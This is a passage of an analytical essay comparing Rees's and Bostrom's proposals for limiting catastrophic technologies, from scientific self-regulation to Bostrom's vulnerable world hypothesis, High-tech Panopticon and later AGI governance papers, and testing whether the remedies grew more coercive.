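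Simple arithmetic supports him. In a world of seven billion people, a one-in-ten-million chance of killing everyone amounts to an average of 700 deaths. No ethics committee would approve a drug trial with that expected death toll unless the expected benefit were enormous. At a one-in-a-billion chance, the average falls to seven. These figures also leave out future generations. Rees cites the philosopher Derek Parfit, who asked how much worse it would be to lose all of humanity than 90 per cent of it. Some people answer that it is only about 10 per cent worse. Others think it incomparably worse, because extinction also prevents the lives of everyone who might have come later. On that view, even a one-in-a-trillion chance may deserve some thought.

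But no scientist can honestly promise such odds based on a theory. Rees imagined a congressional committee asking him whether there was really less than a one-in-a-billion chance that he was wrong, and said he would feel uncomfortable answering yes. An estimate of a very small risk is only as reliable as the theory behind it, and physicists have been wrong about theories much more often than once in a billion.

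Forbidding an experiment also means giving up its possible benefits, which Rees, borrowing a phrase from Freeman Dyson, called "the hidden cost of saying no". The same collision might lead to a new source of energy, for example, though Rees thought this very unlikely too. He thought the decision should depend on how the two unlikely outcomes compare. This is sensible but hard to apply, since nobody can reliably say which of two tiny probabilities is larger.

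A successful run would not show that the risk had been worth taking. In his 2004 lecture *Science in a Complex World*, Rees compared the Cold War to Russian roulette with a prize of a hundred pounds. Five out of six players would walk away richer, but they would still have been idiots to play. The comparison understates the moral problem, because someone who plays Russian roulette risks only their own life.

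The Manhattan Project's physicists judged in secret that the first atomic test would not ignite the atmosphere, and the public had no say. Rees's references to the public and to a congressional committee imply that physicists should not decide alone whether to accept such a risk for everybody. He did not say who should decide, and Congress represents only one country, while a strangelet would threaten all of them. In the accelerator case, the press also made physicists justify themselves, which is evidence against leaving a scientific community entirely to its own judgement.

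### Slowing some science

Rees (2003) titled one chapter of *Our final hour*, the American edition of his book, "Slowing science down?" A review in Universe Today read the book as recommending continued exploration with extra precautions. In his Rotblat lecture, Rees was blunter, calling it naive to hold back the sciences behind the nightmare scenarios. He claimed that nuclear physics had saved more lives through medicine than nuclear weapons had ended. Early steam boilers killed hundreds of people and most surgical procedures were once dangerous, so a ban on everything risky would have stopped both.

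Rees accepted that the comparison with boilers is limited, because an exploding boiler harms the people nearby, while some modern experiments could have global effects if they went wrong. He therefore expected scientists to find more and more research that they could do but should not, for ethical or prudential reasons. His position here was closer to Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment than to Joy's willingness to limit whole kinds of knowledge.

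Funding is a fairly gentle way to choose which research goes ahead. Rees (2006), in *Science may be 'running out of control'*, noted that scientists can do far more research than society wants or can afford, so somebody is always deciding what to leave undone. He thought the existing choices were poor, because medical research concentrated on the diseases of rich countries and neglected tropical infections, while renewable energy got too little support. In the interview with Vision he hoped for pressure to redirect technology towards environmentally benign uses and to "underplay" the most threatening ones. A grant panel can favour solar cells over a dangerous virus without forbidding anything, but it has no control over a laboratory with its own money.

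Rees remained opposed to a general slowdown. When Horgan asked him years later, in *Cosmic Thinker Worries about Ends of Science and Humanity*, whether humanity was doomed, Rees said no, and added that reducing the risks did not require slowing technology down. He was talking about climate change and extinctions, for which he wanted cleaner energy sooner. His answer is harder to apply to engineered viruses, because more research can increase the risk as well as reduce it.

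### Why a moratorium became harder

Rees admired the molecular biologists who paused some gene-splicing experiments in the 1970s, but he did not expect others to repeat such a pause easily. In a Guardian article quoted in Physics Today's *Martin Rees* (2006), he wrote that a voluntary moratorium would be harder to achieve because the academic community had grown and competition, sharpened by commercial pressure, was more intense. By 2014 he was more pessimistic. The Vatican paper calls similar self-regulation "far less likely" and adds that the community was also far more international.

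These changes weaken a moratorium. In a large field, a researcher who breaks the agreement may never meet the colleagues who kept it, whereas in a small one, where most people know each other, she would soon have to face them. Competition makes it harder to wait, because a laboratory that keeps the agreement can lose a discovery, and the credit for it, to one that does not. A company also has investors to satisfy, and may care more about a patent than about the good opinion of virologists.

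Rees wrote in 2006 that if a single country imposed regulations, its most dynamic researchers and companies would move somewhere more permissive. He said this was already happening in stem cell research. This is an objection to national law as much as to self-regulation, because the work may continue abroad, perhaps under less careful supervision.

Rees did not think worldwide agreement would be enough either. In his 'running out of control' essay, he imagined a case in which all the world's academies judged some research too dangerous and every country banned it. He still doubted that anyone could enforce the ban, since governments had failed to stop drug smuggling or murder. When the Carnegie Council interviewed him twelve years later, he made the same point about drug and tax laws.

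His attitude to this problem seems to have shifted. In the 2006 essay he attributed to "cynics" the claim that someone, somewhere will eventually do anything technically possible. He called the claim exceedingly dangerous, whether or not it was true, because people who believe it stop trying to make the world safer. But in 2014 he feared much the same thing himself, and in 2018 he called it his greatest worry about biotechnology and cyber attacks. A person can expect some violations and still work to make them rarer, so these views don't quite contradict each other. But from 2014 onwards his case for voluntary restraint could not rest on a belief that everyone would join in.

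### Surveillance and the disaffected loner

If anyone with ordinary laboratory equipment could pose the danger, the authorities would have to watch everybody, not just known terrorists, to protect people. In the Carnegie interview, Rees said that biotechnology and cyber attacks would increase the tension between freedom and security.

Rees disliked universal surveillance and was not sure it would work. In the Rotblat lecture he thought it would be hard to eliminate the risk even with very intrusive surveillance. In the Vatican paper he wrote that some risks would remain unless society adopted measures that were themselves "unpalatable", such as intrusive universal surveillance. This later wording is slightly more favourable to surveillance, because it implies that watching everyone might remove the danger. He still did not recommend it, and he described complete security against biological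 attack and accident as unrealistic.

The danger would also be smaller if fewer people wanted to do harm. When Vision asked Rees whether the threat called for individual moral restraint, he agreed and said he hoped society would change so that fewer people felt disaffected. Such a change would not reduce anyone's privacy. But it cannot be a complete solution if Rees is right that every country will still have some embittered loners and that each of them will become more powerful.

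In the Rotblat lecture Rees also asked whether civilization could be safeguarded without sacrificing human "diversity and individualism", a question he called stark and left unanswered. The political theorist Francis Fukuyama had feared that people would use drugs to tone down extremes of mood and behaviour until humanity became docile. Rees had the opposite worry, that the natural variety of human personalities includes some very destructive ones.

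### People outside the community

A scientific community can discipline people who want its jobs, grants or respect. It has much less influence over a company that keeps its results secret. A loner who wants to start an epidemic may need nothing more from the community once he has learned the technique.

Amateurs would be even harder to reach. Rees cited Dyson's prediction that children will one day design organisms as casually as Dyson's generation played with chemistry sets, and doubted that ecosystems, or even humanity, would come through unscathed. Such children could cause harm without malice, so the limits of professional discipline matter for accidents as well as terrorism. Rees (2017), in *Curtains For Us All?*, also considered future settlers on Mars. He expected people to regulate genetic modification on Earth but observed that the settlers would be beyond the reach of any rules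 made there.

Accelerators are easier for scientists to control than the biotechnology that worried Rees more. They are large, expensive and impossible to hide, and physicists need public money and hundreds of colleagues to run one. The biotechnology needs none of this. A profession therefore has the least power over research in roughly the cases where Rees thought a single person could do the most damage.

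Rees gave the scientific community a limited role. Scientists should decline the most hazardous experiments and warn of the dangers they see, but the wider public, not scientists alone, should decide how society uses their discoveries. National and international academies can take scientific warnings to heads of state, as the Pontifical Academy of Sciences did over nuclear arsenals in the 1980s. Rees and colleagues in Cambridge also planned a research centre to compile a fuller register of extreme risks and study how to make society more resilient to them. He thought this outside pressure necessary because politicians focus on the next election and shareholders want quick returns.

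Rees gradually gave international bodies a larger role. In 2018 Carnegie Council asked him whether nations should give up sovereignty to an organisation like the International Atomic Energy Agency or the World Health Organization. He thought health, energy and water shortages might need such bodies, and that climate rules had to apply globally, but on biotechnology he mainly expressed doubts about enforcement. According to a review in The Irish Times, his 2022 book *If Science Is to Save Us* argues that nations must be willing to cede some sovereignty to expert international bodies to regulate dangerous technologies. The World Health Organization is a limited model for this, since it can advise governments but cannot enter a laboratory without consent.

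Some people will still evade every rule, but Rees's comparison with drug laws is less discouraging than he makes it sound, because a law can prevent a lot of smuggling without stopping all of it. Whether that is good enough depends on how much damage one offender can do. A system that prevents nine breaches out of ten is worth having if each breach causes a serious but local disaster. It is not enough if a single breach could destroy civilization, and neither professional disapproval nor ordinary law enforcement can guarantee stopping every offender.

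## Nick Bostrom: states monitor and a global authority compels

Rees expected some people to evade any rule and doubted that even intrusive surveillance would catch them all. Bostrom asked what it would take to catch all of them. He answered that states would need to be able to watch everyone within their borders, and that an authority above them would need the power to make every state do so.

### What the hypothesis claims

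Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He thinks that humanity has avoided one through luck, since nobody has been especially careful about what to invent, and that people cannot un-invent a technology.

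The vulnerable world hypothesis is, roughly, that the urn holds at least one black ball. In its exact form, it states that continued technological development will eventually give humanity capabilities with which civilization's devastation is extremely likely. The only exception is if civilization has moved far enough out of what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He uses this term for the present world order, which he defines by three features:

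- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot watch people and intervene reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even by doing something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
- **Limited global governance.** The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly when vital national security interests are at stake.
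- **Diverse motives.** Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few actors, the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom calls the condition "semi-anarchic" rather than anarchic because states already control a great deal. But even well-run states fail to prevent some murders, and a similar failure rate could be disastrous if each murderer could destroy a city.

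Devastation means any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent lasting over a decade. In 2019, 15 per cent of the world's population of about 7.7 billion was almost 1.2 billion people. Bostrom notes that 15 per cent is more than double the share of humanity killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. World GDP fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression.

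Bostrom set the threshold below human extinction because he wanted to know when a disaster would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic changes in government. He assumed that even people who deeply distrust surveillance would accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region.

The hypothesis does not imply that civilization is doomed, because people could change the semi-anarchic condition in time, or an affordable defence could end the danger. Bostrom also counts scientific ideas, ideologies and ways of organising people as technologies, so a new method of running a criminal gang could in principle be a black ball.

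### Szilard's dilemma

Bostrom imagines a history, which he calls "easy nukes", in which a battery, some metal and a piece of glass are enough to cause a nuclear explosion. Szilard discovers this but again cannot persuade his colleagues to keep quiet without spreading the secret. Even if they all kept quiet, that would only delay the problem, because physics would advance until any inventive science student could work out the method.

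A government ban on nuclear physics poses the same dilemma. Officials cannot explain the ban without giving the secret away, so students and lecturers forced out of their field try to guess what the danger is. Some guess correctly and tell their friends to impress them. An opponent of the ban may publish the secret in protest. Even if nothing leaks in the United States, physicists elsewhere will eventually make the same discovery.

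After nuclear explosions have destroyed the first few cities, governments might try to confiscate the materials instead. They could hardly eliminate metal, but they could ban glass and seize batteries. Even then, pieces of glass would lie around for decades and some people would hide their batteries. Bostrom expects harsh punishment, perhaps execution on the spot, along with paid informants and frequent police raids on homes, since the authorities could not otherwise tell who was building a bomb in a kitchen. Many cities would still be lost, and the survivors would live without glass or electricity. This is Bostrom's optimistic version; in his pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can build a bomb.

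Bostrom chose the details so that every ordinary safeguard would fail. The method is easy to rediscover, the materials are everywhere and there is no defence against the explosion. Real weapons have usually lacked at least one of these properties. Nuclear weapons, for example, require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The story illustrates what a black ball would be like, but it is not evidence that one exists.

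### Four kinds of vulnerability

Easy nukes are one of several ways Bostrom thinks technology could devastate civilization. He distinguishes four types, which differ in whose behavior would have to change.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example | Whose conduct must change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual brings it about | Easy nukes | Individuals and small groups |
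| Type-2a | Powerful actors can devastate civilization and have an incentive to do so | A nuclear first strike that the attacker expects to survive | States and other powerful organisations |
| Type-2b | Very many people gain from slightly harmful acts that add up to devastation | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Ordinary people and companies, and the governments that regulate them |
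| Type-0 | People use a technology without realising that it will devastate civilization | A physics experiment that converts the Earth into strange matter | Scientists, funders and officials who approve the work |

Whether a technology counts as Type-1 depends on how easy it is to use and how much harm each use does. If five moderately skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably escape, so Bostrom thinks this might not threaten civilization as a whole. But if the same five people could spend the year making a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, he would expect civilization to be destroyed within a few years, because only one group would have to succeed.

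Nuclear missiles hidden in submarines helped to keep the Cold War stable, because neither superpower could expect to destroy all the other's weapons in a surprise attack. In his Type-2a example, Bostrom imagines that submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect. Each government would then have feared an imminent attack and had a strong reason to strike first. Closer surveillance of citizens would not help, because the danger comes from the governments themselves.

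Type-0 is Rees's worry about particle accelerators. To show that experts can get such calculations wrong, Bostrom cites the American Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. The designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but it was 15 because a form of lithium they had thought would stay inert contributed to the reaction. Radioactive fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Luckily, the physicists made this mistake about the size of a bomb and not about whether the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

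An accident can also result from rivalry. Bostrom imagines that the leaders of the Manhattan Project had calculated a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere and needed another ten years to settle the question. They might have tested the bomb anyway for fear that Germany would get one first. If the test had then ignited the atmosphere, he would classify the disaster as Type-2a, because better calculations would not have removed the pressure to go ahead.

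### Ruling out the alternatives

Bostrom considers four general ways to protect a vulnerable world: restrict technology, change people's motives, establish extremely effective preventive policing, or establish effective global governance. These follow from his definition of the hypothesis, which predicts devastation if technology advances while the three features of the semi-anarchic condition persist. A general solution therefore has to stop the advance or remove at least one of the features.

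Bostrom quickly dismisses stopping technology altogether. He defines technology so broadly that this would mean ending almost all invention everywhere, which he considers unrealistic. He also thinks permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. The argument is good, but it doesn't apply to Joy, who wanted to give up only certain technologies. Bostrom agrees that it can make sense to abandon particularly dangerous lines of work.

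He develops this milder idea into a principle of "differential technological development", under which people slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. It can help even if people eventually invent everything possible, because the order of inventions still matters. A vaccine helps much more if it arrives before the engineered disease. But if destruction remains easier than defence, the principle only delays the danger. It also requires people to guess which inventions will be dangerous, which he admits is difficult.

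Changing people's motives is a poor defence against Type-1 dangers because a few people with the wrong motives are enough to cause disaster. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk by only about 5 or 10 per cent. The reduction is so small because he is uncertain how destructive a new technology would be. He treats it as roughly equally likely that a weapon would let one person kill a million people, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. The number of attackers needed to devastate civilization is therefore just as uncertain, with each tenfold range about as likely as the next.

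Suppose the residual is one person in a million, or about 7,700 people worldwide, and the number of attackers needed is between 1 and 7,700. That range covers about 3.9 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Halving the residual to 3,850 prevents disaster only if the number needed is between 3,850 and 7,700. A factor of two is 0.30 of an order of magnitude, so the risk falls by 0.30/3.9, or about 8 per cent. Removing nine-tenths of the residual would reduce the risk by only about a quarter. Halving the residual would reduce the risk by 10 per cent if the range covered three orders of magnitude and by 5 per cent if it covered six, which matches Bostrom's estimate.

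The result depends on spreading the uncertainty evenly across orders of magnitude. If we knew that a disaster required 5,000 attackers, halving the residual would prevent it. The calculation also ignores the fact that with half as many potential attackers, the first attack would probably come later, which might leave time to develop a defence. Bostrom limits his claim to first-order effects, so he may have had something like this in mind.

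Better motives could do more where fewer people have the power to cause harm. If only scientists in one kind of laboratory can use a new technique, screening applicants could make the first few years noticeably safer. Two hostile superpowers would be much less dangerous if they felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. With Type-2b problems, however, Bostrom suspects that a gain of less than 1 per cent of income might tempt half the world's population into a harmful act. Enough added altruism to raise that threshold to 2 per cent would save civilization only if the gain fell between the old threshold and the new one.

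He then turns to more specific measures:

- **Secrecy** may slow the spread of a discovery, but somebody else can make it independently.
- **Control of materials** works for enriched uranium but not for glass, or for anything else that the economy uses everywhere.
- **Deterrence** cannot stop people who are willing to die or go to prison, however certain they are to be caught.
- **Caution and risk assessment** may prevent an accident, but only if less careful people do not then go ahead with the same experiment.

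That leaves policing and global governance. Good enough surveillance could let a state stop individuals from using a Type-1 technology, but it wouldn't stop the state itself from launching a first strike. Bostrom thinks better domestic control might even make wars worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on modern states' ability to tax, conscript and spread propaganda. A global authority could forbid all states to use such a weapon, and it could send inspectors to check that they comply.

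Some dangers require both state surveillance and a global authority. If a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, one country without adequate surveillance would endanger all the others. Bostrom compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates, even if it refuses surveillance because its constitution protects privacy. A global authority would have to make it comply. This is the most coercive part of his scheme, because it would impose surveillance on a population whose own government had decided against it.

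Bostrom rules out the other safeguards more convincingly as general defences than as defences against any particular danger. He shows that secrecy, material controls and deterrence each fail in some cases, but he does not estimate how often all three would fail together. A plot that survives one safeguard may still fail at another. He could answer that easy nukes would defeat all of them, but the weight of that answer depends on how likely such a technology is, which he does not claim to know.

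### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom illustrates extreme preventive policing with a system he calls the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI programs interpret the wearer's hand movements, surroundings and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" in a monitoring station watches the feed. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation, or send an inspector, a drone or the police. People may take off the tag only in places that have enough sensors of their own.

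The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until an investigation needs them, and people and software watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom explains in a footnote that he chose the Orwellian name deliberately, to remind readers of the full range of uses such a system could have. He also mentions a smaller version in which only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" would wear tags. This version would be cheaper and less intrusive for everyone else, but it would miss anyone the authorities did not already suspect.

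Bostrom says that if monitoring one person for a year cost around US$140, monitoring everyone would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP. Monitoring 7.7 billion people would cost about $1.08 trillion a year, which is below 1 per cent only if world GDP exceeds $108 trillion. In 2019, world GDP was roughly $88 trillion at market exchange rates, so the cost would have been about 1.2 per cent. At purchasing-power parity, which allows for lower prices in poorer countries, world GDP was roughly $135 trillion and the cost about 0.8 per cent. His claim therefore holds for that year only on the purchasing-power measure, although the difference is small.

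Market exchange rates are probably the better measure for cameras and data centres, which countries buy on world markets, while purchasing power is more relevant to the wages of monitoring staff. The global average also does not show who would pay. In a country where the average income is $700 a year, the system would cost a fifth of that income, so richer countries would presumably have to finance the surveillance of poorer ones. The $140 figure is also only an assumed future price. Bostrom thought the system might even save money by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime, but he did not estimate the savings.

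Staffing seems affordable too. If the software wrongly flagged each person once a year, officers would have to review about 21 million feeds a day. At five minutes each, that would take some 220,000 officers working eight-hour shifts. It would be much harder to make the system catch almost every real attack. If it stopped 99.9 per cent of 7,700 would-be attackers, seven or eight would still succeed. Civilization could survive the loss of seven or eight cities, but not the release of as many pathogens if each could kill billions.

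Bostrom suggests two ways societies might come to accept such a system. They could drift into it, as convenient devices and services collect more information about everyone. Or a few spectacular attacks could frighten governments into a crash programme. He expects that after losing several cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. But a danger that gives no such warning might never create the political will to build the system.

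### Why build it before the danger appears

Bostrom argues that if governments wait until somebody finds a black ball before they build a surveillance system, they may not have time to build it. A respected laboratory might publish a paper, and within a week a blogger might explain how anyone could use the result for mass murder. Governments would then have days or even hours to respond, but a reliable surveillance system would take many years to build.

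International agreement could take longer still. During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that nuclear war might destroy them, and scrapping most of their weapons would have saved a great deal of money. Bostrom estimates that the world spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear arms. Yet decades of negotiation produced only limited disarmament. A more frightening technology might make governments more willing to cooperate, but it might also give them more to gain by cheating. Governments could disagree about whether the danger existed, or be unable to explain it publicly without telling people how to cause it.

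Bostrom does mention the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out ozone-destroying chemicals, as a case in which states solved a global problem. The example is useful, but replacing a refrigerant threatens a state's security much less than giving up its best weapon.

As a compromise, Bostrom suggests that governments could build the surveillance system in advance but leave most of it switched off. They could also divide control of it among several independent bodies, which he calls "structured transparency". He accepts that having the system ready would make oppressive rule more likely, but thinks the protection might be worth that risk. He adds that building it carefully in a calm period might prevent governments from rushing into a worse project in a panic.

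This argument justifies early preparation only if a sudden black ball is likely enough. If dangerous technologies usually become easier to use over several years, governments could start with licences and laboratory checks, then add surveillance as the evidence grew. Bostrom acknowledges that a new technology might at first require specialised equipment and training. His case for preparing early therefore depends mainly on discoveries that anyone could use at once.

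### What scientists can still do

Bostrom has less faith in scientific self-regulation than Rees does. In a footnote, he writes that attempts at self-censorship appear to have been "fairly half-hearted and ineffectual". He says "appear" because the most successful attempts may have left no public trace. He grants that the real Szilard had some success persuading physicists not to publish, but thinks the debate over whether to censor avian flu research may have drawn more attention to the results.

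He gives practical reasons for this failure. If one journal rejects a dangerous paper, its author can send it to a less careful journal or post it online. Most scientific communities also have little expertise in security and no means of enforcing secrecy, and they reward whoever publishes first. Since any one of many researchers can release a result, secrecy can fail even if nearly all of them want to maintain it.

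In another footnote, Bostrom doubts that appeals for caution can do much when the risk-taker gains the profit or prestige and everyone shares the danger. He calls this a coordination problem and suggests that it may require stronger global governance. For example, a laboratory director might want to wait but expect a rival to publish first. She would face the same rival however conscientious she was, so a rule that binds both laboratories might work better than an appeal to her conscience.

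Bostrom also wants individual scientists to hold back. He tells researchers not to work on biological weapons, or on ways of altering the climate that would let random individuals make drastic changes on their own. He also asks them to think twice before speeding up technologies such as DNA synthesis machines. He rejects the excuse that somebody else will do the work anyway. He argues that if a scientist's efforts make no difference to when a discovery happens, they waste time and money. If they do make a difference, holding back delays the danger, and even a month could matter while others are developing a defence.

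This leaves room for the kind of personal refusal that Joy wanted. Joy hoped that refusal, backed by inspection, would prevent certain technologies from being developed, whereas Bostrom expects it only to delay them and to influence which ones arrive first.

### How much he actually recommends

Bostrom's conclusions are more cautious than the Panopticon suggests. He regards it as an open question whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel at all confident that it is false. He also presents his argument as only a *pro tanto* reason for stronger policing and global governance, one that other reasons may outweigh.

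Bostrom says that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. Someone who thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of being true should therefore give the reason about a tenth of the weight that a person certain of it would. That weight could still be large, given the number of lives at stake, but a reasonable person could decide that the loss of freedom is too great.

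Bostrom names several disadvantages of his remedy, including help for despots, pressure to conform and the chance that a harmful ideology could permanently capture a world government. He barely discusses them because he thinks people already know them well, and he says that leaving out the counterarguments does not mean they are weak. Readers who quote the Panopticon as his policy ignore this warning. But because he never weighs the disadvantages, he cannot show that surveillance is worth having.

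Bostrom also limits what the surveillance is for. The hypothesis supports a capacity to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly opposes, such as destroying a city, but gives no reason to police minor offences or unpopular opinions. The global authority would need to prevent great-power wars and races to build weapons of mass destruction, but could leave most other matters to states. Bostrom is less reassuring about legitimacy, because under the hypothesis it would be enough for one superpower to become dominant enough to impose protective measures on everyone else in an emergency.

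Bostrom suggests starting with partial measures in the areas where a black ball seems most likely, and his examples come from biotechnology. Besides background checks and licences, he proposes that authorities track important materials and equipment and that suppliers find out more about their customers. Laboratories could have better systems for whistleblowers. Funding bodies and ethics committees could ask whether a finding would enable less skilled people to carry out bioterrorism, as well as whether an experiment endangers staff or patients. Governments could spend more on monitoring outbreaks and on better air filters. Joy and Rees could have supported most of these measures.

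Bostrom warns, though, that such measures cover only some possible dangers and may not work for long. He ends by asking anyone with influence over policing or global governance to consider that fundamental change may be the only general protection. Despite his genuine caveats, a reader who finds the hypothesis likely will still feel pushed towards the stronger remedy.

### His later proposals for advanced AI

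In 2019 Bostrom suggested that a race to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, could become a real Type-2a vulnerability. A leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing to a rival who would take greater risks. Bostrom's general remedy for that type of danger was effective global governance. He has since written about who should govern advanced AI and how fast it should arrive, a subject that tests this remedy.

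Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposed a much milder arrangement. One or more companies would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work, and people and governments around the world could buy their shares. Each company's home government would regulate it and could vet staff, block dangerous products or stop the development of more advanced models until they met safety standards.

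Foreign investors would have votes and a share of the profits, which Bostrom hoped would make their countries less desperate to race. He also considered giving several countries cryptographic keys, so that a large enough group of them could shut down the company's data centres if the host government seized it. This would limit the state's power as well as the company's, which makes it very different from a world authority that can impose its will on any nation.

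Bostrom's reasons were largely practical. He thought that a new international agency could take years or decades to set up and would probably still struggle to enforce its rules. Shareholding relies on existing laws, and governments could add treaties later. He treated tougher measures as options, such as having the host country license a single company and press other countries to ban its competitors. In a preamble to the paper, he called the model "basically the status quo" and said he was not putting it forward with very high conviction.

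Six years earlier, Bostrom had called the status quo the semi-anarchic default condition. The two positions are compatible, because the later one concerns the period before superintelligence and compares only arrangements that governments might realistically adopt. But he did not insist on global compulsion when he considered a specific technology with little time to prepare. He had earlier argued that international agreement is slow, and he now treated that slowness as a reason to work with existing institutions.

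Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, moved further from strict enforcement. He compared developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. In his simplest model, people live another 40 years on average without superintelligence, and another 1,400 if it succeeds and cures ageing. Launching it immediately then increases life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97 per cent, since a 3 per cent chance of 1,400 years is worth roughly 40 years.

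Bostrom's more detailed models allow for safety research and for people's reluctance to gamble with their lives. For many of the values he tried, the best course was to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before fully deploying it. He also listed ways a pause could go wrong. Work might move underground or to less scrupulous countries, and enforcement might create "a strong control apparatus" that pushes the world towards totalitarianism, although in 2019 he had argued that a greater risk of totalitarian rule might be worth accepting for protection against Type-1 dangers.

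The mathematical statistician Olle Häggström read the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he found "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. In the paper's models, moving quickly is often the better choice, but Bostrom considered only the interests of people already alive and said that his analysis did not by itself imply any policy. He left future generations for later work. Including them could greatly change the answer, since a long delay might be worthwhile if it made extinction even slightly less likely.

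Bostrom does not withdraw the vulnerable world hypothesis or replace its general remedy in either paper, but he has chosen softer means for AI. This may be partly because he expects a well-designed superintelligence to provide some of the protection he earlier sought from governments. He suggests it could help countries avoid war and counter new biological weapons. AI would then be a protective technology as well as a dangerous one, but only if its developers first make it safe.

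## Did the remedies really become more coercive?

Joy is often said to have trusted conscience, Rees self-regulation and Bostrom surveillance, which looks like a steady rise in coercion in order of publication. The table uses the four questions about coercion to test this summary. Bostrom's entry covers the full remedy for a vulnerable world, which he describes without endorsing it overall.

| Question | Joy, 2000 | Rees, 2003–2014 | Bostrom, 2019 |
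|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Researchers and companies in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, the fields he wants to limit | Mainly scientists, whom he asks to avoid risky experiments and releases of dangerous pathogens | Everyone, and every state, since one person or country outside the system could be enough for disaster |
| Do they have to consent? | To the oath, yes; to inspection, no, and he expects strong resistance | Largely, since self-regulation needs researchers to agree, which by 2014 he thinks unlikely | No; a global authority would overrule even a state whose constitution protects privacy |
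| How does anyone find out? | Inspectors check laboratories and computer networks, and colleagues report breaches | Journalists and the public question scientists; he finds universal surveillance "unpalatable" | Cameras and software watch people continuously, and inspectors check on states |
| What happens to a refuser? | He names no penalty | Criticism and pressure; he proposes no penalty of his own | Police stop a person before the act, and the global authority compels a state |

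The remedies became less coercive from Joy to Rees, then more coercive with Bostrom, so the summary is wrong about Rees. Joy would have sent inspectors into unwilling companies, while Rees mostly asked scientists to hold back voluntarily.

### What changed, and what did not

The clearest change is in how many people the remedies would control. Joy's inspectors would have dealt with people working in three technical fields, and a farmer or a schoolteacher would hardly have noticed them. In Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon, both would have to wear a tag.

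The purpose of the checking also changed. Joy wanted to verify that people who had given up a line of research were keeping their word. An inspector might find a breach months after it began, which is acceptable if a weapons programme takes years. Bostrom argues that if a technology made mass destruction easy, states would need to be able to intercept anybody who starts preparing to use it. He also mentions extreme measures that a frightened government might try. One, unlike anything Joy suggested, is locking people up when unreliable indicators suggest a more than 1 per cent chance that they will try to destroy a city. Of 100 people just over that threshold, about 99 would never have tried.

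However, Bostrom does not think states would need to prevent every harmful act in advance. Greenhouse gases, for example, build up slowly, so he thinks governments can hold polluters to account afterwards and tolerate a few who escape.

Joy and Bostrom are close in other ways. Joy had already accepted intrusive inspection, and he worried that inspectors would struggle to tell forbidden work from legitimate work. Bostrom has the same worry about surveillance. He says its feasibility depends on how long the destructive act takes, how visible it is, and whether the authorities can distinguish it from behaviour they want to allow. Both want to protect or encourage whistleblowers, and both rely on the Biological Weapons Convention, which Joy took as a precedent and Bostrom wants governments to strengthen. Bostrom's suggested starting points, such as background checks in certain laboratories, are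 milder than the inspection of whole industries that Joy had in mind.

### Urging a remedy and saying what safety would require

All three claim that a given level of safety would require a given level of control. Joy wrote that enforcing relinquishment "will require" verification on an unprecedented scale. In 2014 Rees wrote that some risk of biological attack or accident would remain unless society adopted measures such as universal surveillance. In 2019 Bostrom argued at length that a general defence against black balls would need extremely effective policing and a global authority.

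The three draw different conclusions from the claim. Joy accepted the control because he saw relinquishment as the only realistic option. Rees disliked it and was prepared to live with some of the risk. Bostrom left the choice open.

If we compare only what each author recommended, Joy becomes the most coercive, because he called for compulsory inspection of several industries. Bostrom comes second with licences, staff checks and closer tracking of materials, and Rees is still the mildest. Bostrom's claim about surveillance is conditional, so it does not count as a recommendation, although a critic could reasonably object that readers of the paper are likely to come away favouring surveillance whatever he says about it.

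Three texts would be weak evidence of a trend even if each had proposed a more coercive remedy than the one before. Three remedies of different severity can appear in six orders, and only one is a steady rise, so it would occur by chance one time in six. The result also depends on which texts we choose. With Joy's 2000 essay, his 2006 insurance proposal and Bostrom's 2025 shareholding model for AI, the remedies seem to become less coercive.

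### International control in 1946

Older proposals are a better test, and one of the strictest dates from more than fifty years before Joy's essay. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) advised the American government on how to prevent a nuclear arms race. People usually call it the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after Dean Acheson, who headed the government committee, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the five consultants. Joy described its plan as a form of relinquishment by states.

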